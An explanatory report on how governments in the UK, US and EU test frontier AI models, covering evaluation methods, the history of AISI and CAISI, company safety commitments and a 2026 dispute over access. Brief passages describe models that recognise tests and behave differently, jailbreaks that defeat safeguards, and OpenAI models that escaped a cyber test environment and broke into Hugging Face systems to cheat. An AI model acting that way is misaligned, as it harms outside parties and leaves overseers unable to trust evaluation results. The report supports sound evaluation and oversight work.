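# How governments use AI evaluation results in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

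## What an AI evaluation is and what governments use it for

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. The model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Testers give it tasks, record what it does and score the results. Companies run these tests to compare their products and to decide when to release them. Since late 2023 governments have run them too, mostly on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. Officials want to know before criminals or hostile states do whether a new model would help somebody break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus.

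In the United Kingdom, AI evaluation is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The European Union instead legally requires developers to evaluate their own most capable models.

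The terms used in AI evaluation do not yet have settled meanings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on what "testing" and "evaluation" should mean, in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Even so, most government testing falls into three kinds, depending on what the tester wants to find out.

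### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task. The testers get access to the model, ideally in a version that does not refuse requests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out several methods in October 2024. The cheapest is to ask the model a set of questions on, say, virology, and have a second AI model grade the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. To test computer skills, the testers give the model tools and set it a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which it must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer, or have it attack a cyber range, a simulated network built for measuring attack skills. Specialists may also spend days probing the model by hand. In a human uplift study, the testers compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it with only existing tools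 such as internet search. AISI planned to start with automated tests, which it could run and report within one or two weeks, and to use the slower, more expensive methods where those tests found something worrying.

An evaluation usually produces a number and something to compare it to, such as the success rate of human experts or of last year's models. AISI measures the length of some cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and reports the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time on a fixed computing budget. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set. The set had no tasks longer than 12 hours, so AISI could not determine how much longer a task these models could complete.

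A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections against misuse work. These protections include training the model to refuse, filters that scan questions and answers, and checks on who may open an account. The tester needs the model as customers will get it, with all its safeguards on, and preferably a description of those safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan to repeat the assessment, and judge whether all this is enough. Much of the evidence comes from testers trying to find "jailbreaks", which are wordings or tricks that get forbidden answers out of the model. Testers report which jailbreaks worked and how hard they were to find. These results become outdated because people keep inventing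 new jailbreaks.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a 2024 working draft, describes it as finding out which kinds of behaviour a model prioritises over others. The tester puts the model in conditions close to real use and gives it a choice between behaviours, for instance by setting an assignment it can finish only by breaking a rule. After many runs, the tester reports the percentage in which the model broke the rule. However, a model may recognise the test and behave differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned, says this has become more common.

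The kinds of evaluation overlap, and a test of what a model can do can also reveal how it behaves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses the episode as a case of dangerous capability and misaligned behaviour appearing together.

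### Elicitation, and why the safeguards come off

The same model can score well or badly depending on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. Testers may tell the model to break a problem into steps, give it a command line, let it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research showing that elicitation can improve results as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, reports a finding by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, that on some tasks better elicitation made more difference than a newer version of the model.

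A model's results on long tasks depend heavily on how much computing time it is given. Testers count this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a failure even for a model that could finish with more. The Decoder reports a related finding from the same line of research in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only once the budget passed 10 million tokens.

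How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, depends on whom the government is worried about. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, expects elicitation to match the means of the people likely to misuse the model. Testing for misuse by a foreign intelligence service therefore takes more effort than testing for misuse by a teenager.

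Testers also remove a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a network may still be able to do so, and somebody may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch the other protections on and off. Testers can then compare results with and without safeguards to see how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Because of this practice, a startling result from a government laboratory often describes a model that no customer can use, and the International Network tells evaluators to record which condition they tested.

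For these reasons, a capability result shows the least a model can do. A model that took over a simulated network is capable of doing so, but one that failed might have succeeded with a better prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that security measures must guard against more than the abilities testers have demonstrated, though nobody can be certain how much more.

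Test results give a lower bound on a model's ability, because testers measure only the ability they manage to bring out. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, appears to contradict this when it says that tests of dangerous capability give upper bounds on risk. The two statements can both be true, because a model's real ability sets an upper limit on the harm it can do. A test result is not a reliable lower bound, however, if the model's success was not genuine. Testers who refine prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, so the International Network advises setting aside 20 to 30% of the questions until the tuning is over.

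### From a score to a decision

Before a score can inform policy, someone has to work out what it shows about the model, then what risk that implies, and then what to do about it. Each step requires knowledge that the previous step did not provide.

In an invented example, a company gives a government institute access to its new model, Heron, three weeks before launch, with the safeguards off. The testers run Heron ten times on a cyber range that imitates the office network of a small water company. It takes control of the whole network in three of those runs. The previous model never did so under the same conditions.

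Heron scored three out of ten, but somebody has to read the logs before that score becomes a finding. Suppose that in one of the three successful runs Heron came across a password file that an engineer had left behind by mistake. That run does not count, so the score drops to two. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3% to 56% (an exact 95% confidence interval). The gap between Heron's two successes and its predecessor's none might be luck, so the testers can't yet say that Heron is better. The two genuine successes are still enough to show that Heron can do the task. Nobody was watching the test network for intruders, so the finding is that, with its safeguards off, Heron can sometimes take over a small, unguarded network without human help.

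To assess risk from a test result, the testers need to know about people and places outside the laboratory. CSIS suggests asking which actor they have in mind, what that actor already has, which obstacle the model removes and which obstacles remain. A state's hackers could do this job already, though Heron would save them time. A complete novice might not manage to set it up. The group to worry about is probably a criminal gang with some skill but too few skilled people. Testing whether the gang could get past the safeguards requires a safeguard evaluation. Suppose the testers find a jailbreak after two days. They still don't know how many water companies have networks this weak, though the security agencies may. The resulting claim is that a moderately skilled gang with a jailbroken Heron could attack more small utilities than it can today. AISI calls this work risk modelling, and holds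 that without it nobody can translate test results into assessments of risk.

Real cases show how wide this gap can be. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet when 153 people went into an actual laboratory, in a trial with models from mid-2025, the AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. The protocol result was sound as far as it went. It was a result about writing, and a minister who read it as one about making viruses would have been wrong. (The trial, for its part, cannot vouch for the stronger models that came later.)

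Deciding how to respond to a test result also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, what precautions cost and who has the power to impose them. A minister could warn the water companies, press the developer to repair the safeguards before launch, or do nothing because a rival's equally capable model is already on sale. Engineers can inform that choice, but the test result alone can't determine it. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

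A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which extra precautions or duties begin. Developers set these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that says what the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. In the OpenAI version that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could create unprecedented new routes, and development halts until the protections meet a set standard. The advantage of setting thresholds early is that the company commits itself before it has a launch date to protect. But the levels are described in words, so somebody still has to decide whether, for example, two successful runs out of ten amount to "High". In 2025, several developers applied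 the stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

### Who does the testing

The developer knows the most about an AI model, including its training data, the problems that came up during development and the results of every internal test. It often also has unreleased models more capable than anything on sale. But it has a commercial interest in selling the product. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments without well-designed evaluations risk relying on incomplete or selectively reported information.

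A government institute such as Britain's AISI sees only what the developer agrees to show it. At best, it gets the unrestricted version of the model, the developer's own test results and regular conversations with its engineers. The institute can also build its tests around secret information about who might attack and how, which no company has. As the British technology trade body techUK (2024) explained to its members, AISI is not a regulator and the developer decides whether to release a model; the results serve as early warnings and do not certify a model as safe.

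Private external evaluators, such as METR and the security firm Irregular, bring specialist skill and some independence from the developer. A contract may give them access to a model before release, or they may have to test only the public version. They often have less money for computing, which limits what they can find because elicitation is expensive. Their independence is also limited because a developer that grants access can withdraw it.

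Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information, require access to a model and order a recall, powers listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not have to run any tests itself, and much of its work may consist of reading the developer's tests and asking for better ones.

### What governments use the results for

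AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that its findings inform policy and feed into dealings with companies, security agencies and foreign partners. Across all the countries that test models or make others test them, the uses come to eight:

- Advising ministers: a government institute tells ministers and officials what new models can do, so that they can set policy and spending accordingly.
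- Warning defenders: security agencies turn test findings into advice for the people who protect computer networks and other likely targets.
- Reviewing before release: government testers examine a model before the public gets it and report weaknesses to the developer while there is still time to fix them.
- Restricting a model: a developer or a government limits who may use a model, or holds it back, because of what a test found.
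- Legal duty: a law obliges developers to evaluate their own models and to act on what they find.
- Audit: an independent party checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own safety rules.
- Approval: a developer may offer a model or service to the public only after the authorities have accepted its test results.
- Shared standards: governments agree on how to run and report tests, so that officials in one country can rely on results from another.

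## How testing advanced AI became a government task, 2023 to 2025

At the start of 2023, the companies that built the most advanced AI models were almost the only ones testing them for danger. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote, "We were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress". Within two years, Britain and the United States both had institutes that examined new models before their public release. By mid-2025, both had dropped "safety" from their names.

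### Why developers' own tests were not enough

UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued for government testing a week before he hosted an international summit on AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that developers were competing to build the best models fastest, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He said the UK should not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase his officials had been using since at least September.

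The new institute's founding paper also described practical problems with testing. Developers followed no common standard, nobody outside the companies could verify the results, and some tests required secret knowledge that only governments hold.

Some of these problems don't need a government laboratory. A university or a private auditor could remove the conflict of interest, and a standards body could make the tests comparable. But secrecy makes a tester inside the state necessary, as does ministers' need to understand a technology they may one day have to regulate.

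Sunak also argued that it was too early to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understood. Britain would therefore test AI first, but its testers had no legal right to see a model and had to ask the companies for access, as they still do.

### The Taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit

By then the government had a small team in place. In April 2023 it had announced what became the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June. He found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, employed a single researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his PhD to join. In September the team changed its name, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a report on its first 11 weeks. Its researchers now had more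 than 50 years of experience at the frontier between them, against Rajkumar's three. (This is a flattering way to count a team that was still small.)

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models. Hogarth's advisory board included AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. He also brought in outside specialists, including ARC Evals (later METR), which had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and two founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project came in to develop tests of AI's social effects.

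Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. They also promised to build up measures, tools and public expertise, but did not commit to testing any particular model.

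The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further, agreeing with leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models. In its announcement, the UK government presented this as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge safety. The agreement was not legally binding, however, and China did not sign it, as Information Age noted in *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

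The testing agreement's division of work also suited Britain less well than its ministers suggested. Each government was responsible for the evaluation of models developed in its own country, and most of the companies taking part were American. Britain's claim to test these companies' models rested on a reservation in the same paragraph, which preserved the right of countries where a model is in use to protect their own citizens.

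Also on 2 November, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper listed four subjects for early evaluations:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- societal impacts, among them psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards and security
- loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

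Ministers promised to keep the institute's annual budget at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

By early 2024, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had begun testing models before release. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model this way. In April, it had also run a larger exercise on models already available to the public, and even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

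### The American order and what outlived it

The United States began with a legal duty to report, which President Joe Biden created by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It applied to any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about five times what outside analysts estimated for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers play the part of attackers.

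The duty covered only reporting. The order gave officials no power to test a model themselves or hold back its release, so the government still depended on developers' own tests. Companies could not, however, lawfully withhold bad results from the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

Government testing developed separately. Shortly after the order, the White House announced an American AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Center for AI Safety reported in *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Paul Christiano, who had sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board, became its head of AI safety. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum on joint work between their two institutes. On 29 August the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic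 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research and for feedback to the companies on their safeguards, with the British institute taking part.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. This ended the reporting duty, which was the only compulsory part of the American system. The institute and its two voluntary agreements with companies remained, because neither depended on the order.

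### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies made their most specific promises at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and the large American firms. AGORA, an archive of AI policies, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

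The signatories agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they had chosen them. They would not develop or deploy a model if no precaution could bring its risk back below the threshold. Each would publish a safety framework covering these commitments in time for the next summit, in France. They would also publicly explain any later change of approach.

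The text gave government testing a much weaker role. Companies were to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, again "as appropriate". They did not promise to give any government a model.

When the deadline arrived in February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks such pledges, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Some caught up later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025 four more companies had signed and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi,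 and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

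These marks cover only what the companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and the companies never promised to meet the standards of the nuclear industry. But the Seoul text itself sets a standard on two points. Under the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell when a model had crossed one. The signatories had also agreed to give reasons when they changed course, yet some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

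The frameworks were often vaguest about the commitments that would restrict companies the most. Many said that the company "may consider" pausing development. Several companies measured the risk of their models against what competitors had already released, which means one careless release weakens the standard for everyone else. Still, the Seoul commitments got most of the leading developers to write down what they test for and how they would respond to a bad result, which only a few had done before. Legislators in the European Union and California have since drawn on these documents to write binding rules.

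### From "safety" to "security"

The frameworks were due at the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, but most of the talk there was of investment and adoption. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The British government said it contained too little of practical use about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

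The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Kyle (2025) gave that date in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, and the institute's website also gives it, although some accounts put the change in January.

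In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper of 2023 had listed bias among the things to test. The announcement also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and promised closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

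Much of the work did stay as it was. The April 2024 exercise had covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own, and the renamed institute continued to test all of these. It still depended on the goodwill of developers. It went on studying loss of control too, although the announcement hardly touched on the subject, and in July 2025 it launched a research fund on keeping advanced AI under human control. (The AI Security Institute has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office.)

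In the new name, "security" meant protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, although "AI security" in the founding paper had meant protecting AI systems from theft and attack. The old definition of "AI safety" had already covered harm from the misuse of AI, along with psychological, social and economic harm.

On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI still had the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements, and it made further agreements with developers in 2026. Its new duties were to examine AI systems from rival countries for security flaws and foreign influence, and to resist foreign rules that the US government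 thought would burden American companies.

Critics saw these changes as a retreat. One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed the work on crime but feared that a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed, although the government had promised to tackle them through the institute. The trade magazine Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, took the change as a hint that Britain would follow the United States in seeking growth from innovation with little regulation.

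Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle (2025) told Parliament the same. The tests the institute had chosen to publicise support this claim better than its stated remit does. None of the four areas in the April 2024 exercise concerned bias, but Sunak had named bias and misinformation among the risks to explore, and the Taskforce had recruited people to build social evaluations. The cut was narrower than the critics feared. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 still covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, both of which belong under "societal impacts" in the founding paper. The institute gave up testing for bias and discrimination, and the government did not name another body to take over that work when it announced the change.

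Another defence of the new names is that they allowed government testing to continue after "safety" had become a partisan word. The argument is weaker for Britain, where the Labour government had come to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models and showed no wish to close the institute. The best evidence for it comes from the United States, where Trump's administration cancelled Biden's order on its first day and disliked talk of AI safety, but kept a team in the Commerce Department testing whether private companies' models could help with cyber attacks and weapons. Nobody can know whether that team would have survived under its old name. The administration kept the part of the testing that dealt with threats to national security, which was easier for it to defend than testing for social harm.

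## How the UK institute gets models to test without legal powers

The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. No British law requires a company to provide one, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this. The leading developers cooperated for nearly three years, but the institute's access proved easy to lose. In September 2026, news broke that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute regained access within weeks.

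### The institute at the end of 2026

AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, in July 2026. Ministers had decided to break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI had been part of, and share out its work, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. It gained a new AI Taskforce too, which works on strategy and is not a revival of the 2023 team that became AISI. In October, AISI's website still called it a directorate of the old department.

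The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and splits his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Penketh of the computing society BCS in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister but doesn't add to its powers.

Henry de Zoete is the institute's director. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute had over a hundred technical experts, roughly three times as many as in May 2024. It offers them lower salaries than the private sector does, but Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The conditional budget promise made in 2023 runs to the end of the decade.

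AISI also gives away the software it tests with, so other testers can keep using it whatever happens to AISI's own access to models. Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, lets a tester build an evaluation from a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model is prompted and which tools it gets, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The tester can run the same evaluation on another company's model by changing a setting. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. AISI has since published an engineering playbook that describes the five layers of its testing platform and links to the code where it exists, so that other organisations can copy all or part of the platform.

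### From an agreement to a published result

AISI does not try to test every new model. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available at general tasks. In September 2026, De Zoete similarly wrote that the institute tests "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Developers may therefore release minor updates that AISI has not tested, even if they would have allowed a test.

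The institute needs the developer's consent to test a model. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute's agreements with the major developers are voluntary and provide for access before deployment. The institute has also signed a memorandum on joint research with Google DeepMind. Neither the agreements nor the memorandum gives it a right to any particular model, so a developer can withhold one or decline to supply the version without safeguards that the institute prefers for capability tests.

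Outside testers usually work through an external interface, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The testers send the model tasks and read its responses, while the model stays on the developer's computers. This works well for testing whether a model can break into a network, but it shows much less about how the developer's staff use the model or how closely anyone watches the AI agents running inside the company.

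The developer sets the launch date, so in practice it also decides how much testing the institute can finish beforehand. Automated tests may fit into the last weeks before a launch, but a human uplift study is hard to finish in that time because it needs volunteers and supervision.

AISI then tells the developer what it found and recommends ways to reduce the risk. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan said that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the old technology department's annual report, say that AISI found dozens before models were released. The UK government says this work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but the companies still make those decisions.

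OpenAI and Anthropic have told MPs what they would do about a serious warning. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt a model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it, TVN24 reported in *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if AISI or an intelligence agency produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous. In both cases, the company itself would judge the evidence. Both men also warned that a developer cannot always switch off a model that runs on another firm's computers.

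AISI's testing may never become public. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to show unfinished products, and it prevents working attack methods from spreading. But when AISI publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its results private or never had access to the model.

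### The dispute over American models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. The model has relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Similar organisations in the United States had received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist, and Anthropic did not explain its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did give the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

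Parliament was also having trouble at the time getting access to AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked in July for a meeting with the institute. In a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. He asked de Zoete to reply by 15 September.

De Zoete wrote to the committee that month that Anthropic had made clear on releasing Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Tribune quotes the letter in *Build machines that serve us*. De Zoete added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Mint reported, for example, that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. De Zoete did not explain why the restriction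 on Mythos 5.1 applied to a close ally's testers.

A likely explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

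The American official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". An executive order from earlier in the year had set out a voluntary preview for the US government ahead of any other "trusted partner", as RUSI, a British defence think tank, explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Both can be true if American testers finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release. In that case, the policy set the order of testing but did not ban the British from it. Going second can still rule out a pre-deployment test, because a first review that lasts until launch day leaves no time for another.

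The request may also explain the case of Mythos 5.1, but this is less certain. Politico said that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners abroad. Anthropic has not said publicly that it kept the model from AISI because the US government asked it to.

The timing embarrassed Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He had spent that week at the United Nations in New York, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing that AISI take a leading role in making the technology safe. Donald Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. British officials played down the effect of the American request, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

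They did lobby to change the policy. Narayan later said that the government had worked on it at the United Nations and at a meeting of leading AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

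Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because the model launched 40 days before the reported reversal. Narayan's announcement was narrower than headlines about restored access suggested. The only model he named comes from Google, whereas the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

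### The argument over legal powers

A voluntary system tests the models of developers that cooperate, who may not be the ones that most need an outside check. A company that expects a bad result can offer a shorter test or none. The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made to MPs also depend on access, since AISI would struggle to produce convincing evidence about a model it has never examined. Supporters of legal powers can also point to the European Union, where the Commission can now demand access to a model.

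Labour kept delaying its promised bill on the most powerful models. A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had delayed its consultation, and expected the bill to be very narrow because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or it was considering a statute. Three days later the government published an AI policy update that listed no bill on frontier AI.

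On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, had been examining what rules might be needed to protect human rights when organisations develop and use AI, a much broader concern than AISI's access to unreleased models. Parliament could pass a bill on discrimination or surveillance by AI systems without changing AISI's legal position, and it could give AISI a right to test models without creating a new regulator. The September dispute supports giving AISI that right more directly than it supports a bill on discrimination or surveillance.

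Ministers have mostly argued that the law should deal with AI where people use it. Under this approach, the financial regulator would supervise a bank's use of AI and the medical regulator a hospital's. Britain already has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI, Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In April 2026, ministers were asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, but the question was about the small minority with those capabilities. No regulator supervises a criminal's use of a frontier model to break into a hospital's network, so the best chance to find the danger is before release.

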